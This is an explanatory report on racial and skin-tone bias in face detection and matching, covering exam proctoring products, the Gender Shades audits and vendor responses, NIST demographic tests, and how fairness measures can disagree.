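# Racial bias in facial recognition and exam proctoring software

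## How proctoring software checks faces and how its errors are counted

Proctoring software records and monitors a student during a remote exam and reports events it treats as suspicious. Many universities turned to it in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed their exam halls. It runs on the student's computer and works largely through the webcam, so it relies heavily on detecting the student's face. Some products also check that the face belongs to the student who is supposed to be taking the exam.

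If the software cannot find a student's face, the student may be unable to start the exam, or the instructor's report may list them as missing when they were present. During the pandemic, face masks caused this failure for reasons unrelated to race. Minnesota State University, Mankato, warned instructors in *Updating Respondus Settings to Fix Known Issue with Facial Recognition and Masks* that masks could cause the widely used Respondus Monitor to keep students from starting a quiz, pause the quiz or needlessly flag their recordings (mark them for a person to review for possible cheating). Students with dark skin have had the same problems with their faces uncovered. Most documented failures of proctoring software are failures to find a face, while cases of mistaken identity are fewer and come from a different operation.

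People commonly use "facial recognition" for four different operations. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face, and where. Face verification checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Face identification searches a database for the person in an image, as police do with a picture of a suspect. Face classification estimates an attribute such as sex or age. Verification, identification and classification all require a detector to find the face first, as Klum and Smetters (2022) explain in *Algorithm Fairness and Respondus Monitor Proctoring*, a study for Respondus, the company that makes Respondus Monitor. A student whose face the detector misses therefore cannot pass an automated identity check.

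Vendors define facial recognition differently. Proctorio, a rival of Respondus, published a blog post in 2021 on why it does not use the technology. The post first defines facial recognition as checking whether two pictures show the same face, which is verification, but then adds that it needs a database of faces tied to names, which is identification. ExamSoft, whose exam program is common in American law schools, uses "recognition" only for the database search. In *The Difference Between Facial Recognition and Facial Authentication or Identification*, ExamSoft complains that it has been caught up in confusion between that search and its own one-to-one check, yet its 2023 brochure calls the one-to-one check "facial identification analysis". When a vendor says it does not use facial recognition, readers therefore need to know which operation it means.

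### One exam, step by step

Respondus Monitor is a good main example because about 1,500 colleges and universities use it, by Klum and Smetters's count, and several universities have published their instructions for it. When setting up an exam, an instructor chooses the steps of a "startup sequence", which TCU's guide for teachers, *Enable Respondus Monitor*, lists in order. The student tests the webcam, reads the instructions and tips, takes a photo of themselves, holds an ID card up to the camera and pans the camera around the room. The software does not compare the card with the student. Respondus (2026) states in its privacy policy that it only stores the picture of the card for the instructor, so any comparison of the two faces is left to the instructor.

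The last step in the sequence is face detection, in which the software searches the webcam picture for a face. If it finds none, the student cannot begin the exam unless the instructor has unticked a checkbox that enforces this. A second checkbox makes the software warn the student each time it loses their face during the exam. *Addressing Respondus Questions*, pandemic-era advice for George Mason University faculty from the Stearns Center for Teaching and Learning, notes that both boxes were ticked by default, and TCU recommends leaving both on. That recommendation is reasonable if the problem is a bad camera angle, which the student can fix, but it helps much less if the problem is the detector.

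Once the exam starts, the software analyses the webcam video and lists events. Respondus explains the main flags in its guide for instructors. "Missing from Frame" means the software could not detect the student for a period of time, and "Low Face Detection" means it found no face for a significant portion of the exam. Other flags mark a second person in view, a lost internet connection or an attempt to switch to another application. The list also records a failed face check before the exam, a warning to the student about failed detection, and a student's decision to turn the warnings off. If the detector keeps losing a student who is in plain view of the camera, that one fault can produce four different flags.

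Respondus Monitor's "Different person in Frame" flag means that someone other than the person who started the exam may have appeared. According to the privacy policy, the software makes a template (a numerical summary of a face) at the start of the exam and compares it with any face in the later video. This goes beyond detection to verification, which is deciding whether two images show the same person. The company says that it never links the template to a name, that the template stays in temporary memory on the student's computer until the exam ends, and that a university can switch the feature off. Klum and Smetters wrote in 2022 that Respondus Monitor uses detection and not recognition to determine whether a student is present. Their statement is compatible with the newer policy, but it covers only presence.

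After the exam, the instructor sees a class roster that gives each student a "Review Priority" of low, medium or high. Respondus computes it from the webcam video, data about the computer and network, and the student's actions in the exam, but its guide does not give the weights. For each student, the instructor can also see the recording and a timeline with flags marked in red. The instructor can choose how readily the software flags a missing face. The "Relaxed" setting relies less on face detection and more on whether a person is somewhere in the picture, while "Strict" adds a flag for a face that is partly out of view. Bridgewater State University's *What is Respondus Monitor and how do I Use it in Blackboard?* states that instructors can change this setting after the exam, and that the priorities and the ranking of students then change immediately. The same recording can therefore get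 a higher or lower priority depending on the setting. Respondus tells instructors that "flags aren't cheating" and leaves them to decide whether a student cheated.

Proctorio handles the start of an exam differently. If the webcam cannot pick up the student after several attempts, a support chat opens and an employee helps the student through, according to Proctorio's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The exam clock does not start until these checks are over, so a delay can upset the student and may use up part of the testing window, but it does not reduce exam time. During the exam, Proctorio detects faces and gaze (the direction in which a face is turned or looking) if the exam's administrator has enabled this. In the 2021 blog post, the company wrote that it had no need or interest to identify a test taker. Its current FAQ, however, offers an option called Live ID, in which a human agent or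 an automated service compares the student's image with the ID card before the exam begins. The automated version is verification. Live ID is optional and many Proctorio exams will involve only detection, but it is no longer accurate to describe Proctorio as a whole as detection-only.

Proctorio uses a "suspicion level" instead of Respondus's three priorities. Cal State Fullerton describes it to instructors as a percentage that combines the video frames judged suspicious with other abnormal behaviour. Proctorio emphasises in *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide* that the level results from settings the administrator chooses and is zero by default. Another vendor, Honorlock, says in *ID verification and authentication* that it uses no face recognition. It says that its software flags an incident when it finds no face, or several, and that a live proctor may then step in.

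ExamSoft's ExamID is the clearest case of verification among these products. The student sets a baseline photo on first use, and before each later exam the software takes a new picture and compares it with the baseline. Faculty can give out an override code after checking a student's identity by hand, according to ExamSoft's *ExamID* specification. A student who fails the comparison can still sit the exam, but the failure is recorded for an administrator to review, according to ExamSoft's *Exam Integrity and Authentication Streamlined to Make Exam Day More Secure* (2023). ExamSoft had made this deferred identification the default by January 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Report alleges bias in ExamSoft facial recognition feature, proposes improvements*, published that month.

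In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered ExamSoft's exam program, Examplify, and found that it can repeat the face comparison at intervals during the exam if the institution turns this on. Students get no notice of these captures, so their head position and lighting may differ considerably from those in the reference photo. A companion product, ExamMonitor, records the whole session, and ExamSoft says in one brochure that the footage then goes to the proctoring company ProctorU for analysis and review.

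### Thresholds and error rates

Verification software reduces each face to a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score is above a chosen threshold, the software counts the pair as a match. (Burgess and colleagues describe the same rule in terms of distance, where a small distance between two faces counts as a match.) No threshold removes all errors. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the software wrongly rejects, as when a genuine student fails the identity check. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly accepts, as when an impostor passes.

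In a hypothetical example, software with a threshold of 0.70 checks 1,000 genuine students from group A and 1,000 from group B. It rejects 10 students from group A and 30 from group B, so the false non-match rates are 1% and 3%. The disparity, meaning the gap between the two groups' error rates, is 2 percentage points as a difference or 3 as a ratio. The same results can also be accurately reported as acceptance rates of 99% and 97%, which makes the gap seem very small.

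Now let 1,000 impostors try their luck as well, and move the threshold down and up.

| Threshold | Group A rejected (of 1,000) | Group B rejected (of 1,000) | Difference | Ratio | Impostors accepted (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 15 | 1.1 points | 3.75 | 25 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 30 | 2 points | 3 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 90 | 5 points | 2.25 | 1 |

At the lower threshold, fewer genuine students fail in both groups, but more impostors get through. The difference between the groups' error rates nearly halves, but the ratio gets worse because group A's rate falls by a larger proportion than group B's. A vendor could cite the smaller difference and a critic the larger ratio, and both would be accurate. Any disparity figure should therefore be labeled as a difference or a ratio, ideally with the two underlying rates beside it. The number of students matters too. With 100 students in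 each group instead of 1,000, rates of 1% and 3% would mean one rejection versus three, a gap that chance alone often produces.

The trade-off between the two errors also appears in real software. Burgess and colleagues tested several freely available face-matching programs on MORPH-II, a large set of government photographs. VGG-Face wrongly rejected only 4.1% of same-person pairs but accepted 78% of different-person pairs. ArcFace rejected 12% of same-person pairs and accepted only 2.2% of different-person pairs. This comparison is looser than the table above because it involves two programs rather than one program at two thresholds. The researchers thought that programs with false match rates as high as VGG-Face's offered little more than "security theatre".

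Face detection has its own kind of error, the missed detection, in which the software does not find a face that is in the image. These errors are hard to count in video because there is no obvious unit. Klum and Smetters ran Respondus Monitor on 45,186 videos of 3,011 people from Casual Conversations, a public collection made by Meta, and counted only the 126 occasions when the software lost a face for a significant length of time. They excluded those in which the person had left the picture or the video was excessively blurred, which left 92 errors, or 0.2% of videos. But each person appears in about 15 videos, so if every error fell on a different person, about 3% of participants experienced one. The rate per exam could differ again, since a long exam gives errors more time to occur. Excluding blurred videos also matters, because a student sitting in front of a poor webcam would still be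 flagged, whether or not a researcher counts it as the detector's fault.

### The trouble with "false positive"

People who write about face software use "false positive" for at least four different events. In face matching, it means the software accepts a stranger as the right person. In research on face detection, it means the software reports a face where there is none, such as in a poster or a pattern on a curtain. Klum and Smetters explain that because Respondus Monitor flags absence, its false positive is a student reported missing who is actually present. A detection researcher would call that a false negative. In ordinary conversation, a false positive is an innocent student under suspicion.

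A flag can be correct by Respondus's definition even when the student has done nothing wrong. If a student bends down to pick up a pen and the software flags them as missing, the flag counts as a true positive because the student was out of the picture. A low false positive rate in the company's sense therefore doesn't mean that most flags point to cheating. In an older version of its guide, still available as UCA's *Respondus Monitor* help page, Respondus told instructors that flags relying on face detection were often incorrect and that false positives outnumbered true ones. The current version omits that sentence. It gives the example of a "missing" student whose face is clearly visible and says the company is working to reduce such cases.

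It is clearer to name each error by what happened. A missed detection means the software failed to find a face. A false match means it accepted a stranger. A false flag means it flagged a student who did nothing wrong, regardless of whether its earlier steps were correct. Deciding what counts as an error still takes some judgment. Klum and Smetters observe that an instructor may want an alert when a room is so dark that the face barely shows, even if a good detector could find it. They add that the instructor may be annoyed by an alert that a computer scientist would defend, such as one for a student whose hair has fallen over a bowed face. They have a point about the instructor's needs, but the student in the dark room is flagged whether or not the alert counts as an error.

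### How audits sort people into groups

A fairness audit reports a system's errors separately for each demographic group, so someone must first decide who belongs to which group. Some studies use self-reported race. Discrimination law and university statistics mostly use this category, but it covers a wide range of skin tones, and people of different races can have the same tone. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that the performance of face software is more closely related to skin tone than to race, but they used race because the large photo collections have race labels and not skin-tone labels. The race labels also differ between collections. MORPH-II has a separate category for Hispanic people, whereas for VGGFace2, another collection, the researchers counted faces labelled "Caucasian Latin" as white.

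Government tests have sometimes used country of birth, which immigration records contain, as a rough stand-in for race. A Black woman born in the United Kingdom and a white woman born in Kenya would be grouped by those countries, which indicate little about how a camera records their faces.

Other audits label skin directly, usually on the Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists devised its six types to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and they normally run from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). In the Casual Conversations dataset, participants reported their own age and gender, while trained annotators judged their apparent skin tone on this scale. Critics object that the scale has too few steps at the dark end. The newer Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten shades and was meant to cover darker skin better. Ratings on one scale can't be converted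 exactly to the other.

Observers also disagree about skin tone. In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, a study of Respondus Monitor at the University of Louisville, one trained researcher sorted 357 students into six skin-tone categories using an expanded Fitzpatrick scale. A second researcher classified 40 of the same photos and chose the same category only 47% of the time, though the two were within one category of each other in 97.5% of cases. The team merged the six categories into three, which made the labels more consistent but less detailed. It also reversed the scale's usual numbering, so "category 6" means the lightest skin in the Louisville study, while "skin tone 6" means the darkest in the Respondus study.

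Lighting can affect how a rater judges skin tone from a photograph. The Louisville photos came from the exam's startup sequence, and a dim room can make a student's skin look darker and also make the face harder to detect. This could explain some of the link between a "darker" label and a missed detection. Self-reported race does not depend on lighting. The Louisville team had both skin-tone ratings and self-reported race for its students, and a result that holds under both is harder to attribute to lighting.

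## The Gender Shades audit of 2018 and what vendors did next

Gender Shades, the best-known audit of face software by skin tone, grew out of an art installation that Joy Buolamwini worked on as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. The installation let people control projected patterns by moving their heads. The commercial program that tracked their faces worked so poorly on darker-skinned users that the team had a lighter-skinned member demonstrate the installation in public, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photos of herself to several commercial programs. Some found no face, and the rest consistently got her sex wrong.

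The Gender Shades audit measured only the second failure, wrong guesses about a person's sex. Guessing sex is a form of face classification, and it is easy to score because the programs Buolamwini tested gave only two possible answers.

She and Timnit Gebru, then at Stanford, first needed suitable photographs. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government test set, and 86.2% of Adience, a test set for guessing sex and age. Only 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, or about 22, were darker-skinned women, too few for a reliable error rate. Researchers had assembled many larger collections by running a face detector over a mass of photos and keeping the faces it found, so these collections left out anyone the detector missed.

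The two researchers therefore built their own dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and their governments post the portraits online under permissive licences. The six countries had many women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin tones. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new dataset.

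Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, gave each face a Fitzpatrick type, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision. Buolamwini and Gebru merged the six types into lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI) because a rating made from a photo can easily be one step off. They preferred skin type to race partly because racial categories vary between countries. The annotators determined sex from names, titles such as "Ms" and the person's appearance.

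In April and May 2017, Gender Shades tested three products sold to software developers: Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. It included Face++ because earlier studies had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each tended to do better on their own populations.

### How a good average hid the worst group

The table gives the percentage of people in each group whose sex the product guessed wrongly.

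| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft could have truthfully advertised an accuracy of 93.7%, even though about 56 of its product's roughly 80 mistakes were on the 270 or so darker-skinned women. The average also depends heavily on who is in the test set. If the product had the same error rate for each group on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

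Splitting the results by skin type alone, or by sex alone, hides how high the error rates were for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate was 20.8% for darker-skinned women, compared with 12.9% for all darker-skinned people and 10.7% for all women. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people, but nearly all of its errors were on women, and it did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. (Face++ apparently leaned towards answering "male", which would lower its error rate for men and raise it for women.) Researchers call a breakdown by two attributes at once intersectional, and the Louisville team later applied this method to exam flags.

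Within the darker group, error rates were even higher for women with the darkest skin, type VI. MIT News reported that two of the products got their sex wrong 46.5% and 46.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, so photo quality might have explained the differences in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which were consistent and high-resolution and included both lighter- and darker-skinned members of parliament. In this set, Microsoft's product made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The result is persuasive for darker-skinned women, of whom there were about 150, but the comparison with lighter-skinned women is weaker because there were only about 27 of them.

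The audit did not establish the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that dark skin might not be fully responsible and might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman that were rare in the training photos. Later summaries are often more definite. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, describes the 2018 result as a failure rooted in unbalanced training data and evaluation practices. The training data is a plausible cause, but the auditors could not examine it because the vendors had not disclosed it.

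### The retest of August 2018

The three companies received the results in December 2017, with all company names removed, and the paper named them publicly in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the products again in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Each company's overall error rate had also fallen, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points.

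The gaps had narrowed but not closed. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US Congress that the improved products still did better on lighter faces than darker ones, better on men than women, and worst on women of color. IBM had meanwhile published results from its own replica of the audit, with a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women than the auditors had found, 3.5%. It had counted only the answers in which its software reported more than 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer.

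Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's Rekognition misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. Neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

This comparison gives some support to the idea that publicly naming vendors pushes them to improve. The named companies had improved, while the newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, had much the same problem as the named companies a year before. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. IBM may also have started work on its new model before it received the audit's results. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of Watson, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on the model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper", although he added that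 IBM had taken up Buolamwini's questions directly. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. The audit very probably added pressure, but it doesn't explain the whole improvement.

In 2019, IBM released a database of a million face images for studying diversity. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) links the release to the company's contact with Buolamwini. IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

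### Amazon's dispute with the auditors

Amazon, which was selling Rekognition to police forces, replied within a day of the follow-up's release. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, called the paper misleading. His main complaint was that it set out to expose weaknesses in "facial recognition products" but tested facial analysis. Rekognition offers the two as separate features, built on different technology and data, and guessing a person's sex is part of analysis. Wood was right about the wording. His distinction doesn't reduce the 31.4% figure, but it does limit what the figure can be used to show.

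Wood also objected that the auditors had used an outdated version, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018, and that they had not disclosed their confidence threshold. Amazon recommends 99% for police searches. Buolamwini replied, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, that some customers keep using old versions and many leave the default settings alone. She added that software can report high confidence in a wrong answer. The Washington County Sheriff's Office, an Amazon customer, supported her case when it told Gizmodo that "we do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold". It later said that it used Rekognition only for leads and that officers made the decisions.

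Amazon had tested the newer version on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found no significant difference between the groups in how accurately it guessed sex. This evidence is relevant, but Amazon published neither the error rates nor a breakdown by skin type, and a test sorted by ethnicity could miss errors concentrated among the darkest-skinned women. Buolamwini objected that outsiders had too little information about the test photos to assess the claim.

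In a second test, Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. That result would reassure someone worried about being mistaken for a suspect. However, Amazon did not report the false non-match rate, which measures how often the software fails to match two photos of the same person. A student facing an identity check would need to know this rate, which rises as the threshold gets stricter.

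The debate soon moved from accuracy to whether Amazon should sell facial recognition at all. In March 2019, about 45 researchers, some from rival companies, signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*.

### What the vendors withdrew, and newer tests

In June 2020, during the protests for racial equity in the United States, IBM shut down its face recognition service and left the market. Amazon announced a pause of at least a year in police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to police until a federal law regulated it. The protests were the immediate trigger, though a Quartz report listed by MIT News credits *Gender Shades* with inspiring IBM's decision. Amazon's and Microsoft's limits applied only to police, so other customers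 could keep using the software. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would also retire the feature the auditors had tested, which guessed a person's sex from their face.

Recent research has mostly turned to other tasks. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested how well large multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, could sort people into six skin tones. Most models were right between 40% and 50% of the time, about as often as the two human raters in the Louisville study agreed with each other. The models' tendency to err towards lighter tones is more worrying.

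The shortage of suitable test photos also seems to persist. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to estimate skin tones in widely used face datasets on the ten-shade Monk scale. It found that no dataset had a significant share of the five darkest shades, not even FACET or FairFace, which were designed for fairness testing. If the classifier tended to rate skin as lighter than it is, these results would exaggerate the shortage. Even so, anyone repeating the 2018 audit today might have to start by collecting new portraits, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

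Neither study tested guesses of sex, so neither updates the earlier figures. In August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups was 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, 3.6 for Face++, 16.7 for IBM, 22.5 for Kairos and 31.4 for Amazon. Those figures are for old versions, and some of the products no longer exist.

### Guessing sex is different from finding or matching a face

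News coverage soon overstated the result. One Co.Design article in MIT News's list of press mentions presents the research as showing that facial recognition programs "are failing to identify non-white faces". Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classification, not identification. Their 34.7% is the share of darker-skinned women in a set of parliamentary portraits whom one IBM product misclassified as men in the spring of 2017. It does not measure the share of Black women whom face recognition fails to recognise, still less the share of Black students whom proctoring software fails to detect.

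A program can detect a face and still get the person's sex wrong. In her testimony, Buolamwini cited a Microsoft product that detected Michelle Obama's face and captioned her a "young man". The same mistake would not stop a student from starting a proctored exam, because none of the steps described above depends on guessing sex. The error rates aren't directly comparable either, because a random guess of sex is right half the time, while a random guess in a search for one person among a million faces is far less likely to be right.

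The follow-up is even less informative about missed detections, because Raji and Buolamwini excluded undetected faces from their calculations. A product could have missed any number of dark-skinned people without raising its error rate. Buolamwini criticized other studies for this in her reply to Amazon, noting that they often report results only for the faces that the software found.

The audit can still reasonably be read as a warning about other tasks. Buolamwini told MIT News that the data-driven techniques used to guess sex are also used to identify a suspect or unlock a phone, so a weakness in one task could well appear in another. That is a reason to test detection and matching separately, as Buolamwini and Gebru asked other researchers to do. Government tests have since found demographic gaps in matching too, but with a different pattern of errors.

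## Government tests of face matching in the United States and Britain

The largest of these tests comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency responsible for measurement standards. Developers send NIST their face-matching algorithms, and NIST runs them on government photographs that the developers cannot see. In December 2019 NIST published a report on how the algorithms' errors differ between demographic groups. The report covers 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Privacy SOS, a website of the American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch. Eleven of the report's thirteen tests compare two photos (verification), and the other two search a database for one face (identification).

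NIST used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from four collections: police mugshots, photos of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photos, and pictures of travellers at the US border. The mugshots had race labels, but for the immigration photos NIST relied on country of birth, the rough stand-in for race described earlier. The collections differed in quality, which affected the results. Police take mugshots with standard equipment and lighting, while border photos are often badly lit or taken from a poor angle.

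### What NIST found in 2019

In one-to-one matching, false match rates were higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, often 10 to 100 times as high, depending on the algorithm. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. In the application photos, rates were highest for people born in East Asia and in West and East Africa, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women had more false matches than men, but this gap was smaller than the racial gap. Rates were also higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no large gap between Asian and white faces.

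The gaps in false non-matches were much smaller, often less than a factor of three, and followed a different pattern. In the mugshots, the algorithms most often failed to match two photos of the same person when that person was Asian or American Indian, and least often when the person was African American. In the border photos, they failed more often for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. NIST attributed the difference to photo quality. The mugshot results, from photos taken with good lighting and good cameras, show that dark skin does not in itself make a person hard to match.

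Price reported in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019) that African American women had the highest false positive rates in the database search, which used 1.6 million FBI mugshots. But NIST detected no gap in false positives for a few search algorithms, including ones from Idemia of France and NEC of Japan. The algorithms with the smallest gaps were also among the most accurate, so developers did not have to give up accuracy to treat groups more equally.

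The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents vendors, answered that the error rates were low in absolute terms. Only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. This is a fair point about one-to-one checks, where a 100-fold gap could mean 0.001% against 0.1%. It is much less reassuring for a database search, because each search makes many comparisons and every one of them can go wrong. NIST gives a formula for the chance of at least one false match in a database of N photos:

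FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Here FMR is the false match rate for a single comparison, and FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of searches for someone who isn't in the database that nevertheless return a match. With a false match rate of 1% and only 500 photos, more than 99% of such searches would return a stranger. With 100,000 photos, rates of one in a million and ten in a million would give false positives in 9.5% and 63% of searches. (A significant minority of search algorithms don't work as a series of one-to-one comparisons, so the formula does not fit them.)

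### Why the two errors have different causes

Poor photography is a major cause of false non-matches. Underexposure loses detail in dark skin and overexposure loses it in fair skin, so the software can give two photos of the same person too low a similarity score. NIST's current page on the subject, *FRTE Demographics*, also mentions that unadjusted cameras capture the faces of very tall or very short people at an angle. Better lighting and camera positioning can reduce these errors without changing the algorithm.

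False match rates differ between groups even when every photo is excellent. False matches happen mainly because an algorithm gives two different people a high similarity score, and it can give higher scores to strangers in one group than to strangers in another. NIST says this can result from having too few photos of a group in the training data. Some Asian developers' algorithms had better results on Asian faces, which fits this explanation, but NIST did not have the training data to check it.

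A small difference in average similarity can make one group's false match rate many times higher than another's. Suppose that similarity scores between strangers average 0.30 in group A and 0.40 in group B, that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the threshold is 0.70. A false match in group A requires a score at least four standard deviations above average, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. In group B it requires a score at least three above, which happens about 135 times in 100,000, or over 40 times as often.

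Raising the threshold to 0.80 for group B alone would make the two false match rates equal, but the system would reject more genuine matches in group B and would need to know each person's group in advance. NIST's guide *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, explains that systems use one fixed threshold because they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photo. ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard for measuring demographic differences, also recommends one threshold for everyone. Some researchers still report results with a separate, optimised threshold for each group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) includes such results for comparison with earlier work but discourages the practice because it makes systems look fairer than they are.

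The false match rate also depends on which strangers a test compares. If a test pairs people at random, many pairs will consist of a young man and an old woman, or of people from different continents, and almost any algorithm can tell them apart. NIST's current test compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. These pairs give higher false match rates and are more realistic, because an impostor would probably choose to impersonate someone similar.

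### What has changed since 2019

NIST now runs the test continuously. For the current one-to-one tables, it sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate on good portraits is 3 in 100,000. It then reports the lowest and highest rates in any one group, across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Because NIST fixes the overall rate, improvement appears only as a smaller spread between groups or as fewer false non-matches, which NIST measures separately by comparing airport entry photos with good portraits.

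False non-match rates, the share of same-person pairs wrongly rejected, have clearly fallen. In 2019 they ranged from under 0.5% to over 10%. In a talk with data up to 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother showed lasting gains across successive algorithms from one developer, Rank One Computing of Denver, and warned that customers may keep using old versions. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, from March 2026, lists QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate developers. Iris ID, a newcomer, ranked somewhat above the middle of a field of more than 350 algorithms. In its best category, it wrongly rejected 1.08% of same-person pairs at a threshold that let through one stranger in a million. By August, the leading algorithms were converging in accuracy, as Singal reported in *NIST 1:1 results show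 facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (2026).

When an algorithm makes few false non-matches overall, the percentage-point gap between groups must also be small. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* reports that the company's false non-match rate in June 2023 was under 0.65% in every group, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The rates for any two groups therefore differed by less than 0.65 percentage points, although one could still have been several times the other.

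False match rates differ between groups much more than false non-match rates do. In July 2022 NIST published, for each algorithm, the worst-served group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) A score of 1 means equal rates. Nearly all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, while scores for false matches ran from just over 6 to more than 300, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. The Israeli company Corsight scored 1.01 for false non-matches and 20.63 for false matches, yet it announced that it had equal false match rates for men and women across the Black and white test groups. The score and the claim can both be true, since the worst-served group may have been neither Black nor white.

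Idemia made a broader claim that September, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. The company said its algorithm Idemia-009 had near-identical false match rates across groups and was the fairest of the 100 most accurate algorithms. Idemia based the claim on NIST's data but chose the comparison itself.

Newer search results also vary widely. In one example from NIST's 2025 guide, the false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times as high, and a third shows a rate no more than three times that of East European women. These ratios partly reflect the makeup of the test database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. A larger group has more people who could be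 falsely matched. If nearly all the false matches are with women from the same region, adjusting for group size cuts the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold and raises the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold. The adjustment is rough, but it suggests that the unadjusted figures understate the problem for West African women. NIST warns against applying these rates to other databases.

*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that demographic gaps remained even as the top-ranked algorithms changed. Face matching has become more accurate in absolute terms, and some algorithms now have small gaps in false matches, but the field as a whole has not closed them. Buyers therefore need results for the specific algorithm and version they are considering.

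### How fairness measures can disagree

Buyers and regulators would like one number instead of a separate error rate for each of fifty groups, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. An early measure, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, uses the largest gap between any two groups. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, preferred a measure that uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and approaches 1 when one group has all the errors. NIST reports the coefficient next to the worst-group ratio described above, and says that ISO/IEC 19795-10 mandates both. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that the standard doesn't choose a single overall measure.

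These two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. An example with two hypothetical systems and four groups shows how, using false matches per million comparisons. The Gini coefficient here is the average gap between pairs of groups, divided by twice the mean rate.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Gini coefficient | Worst rate ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
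| System A | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| System B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 160 | 0.43 | 2.8 |

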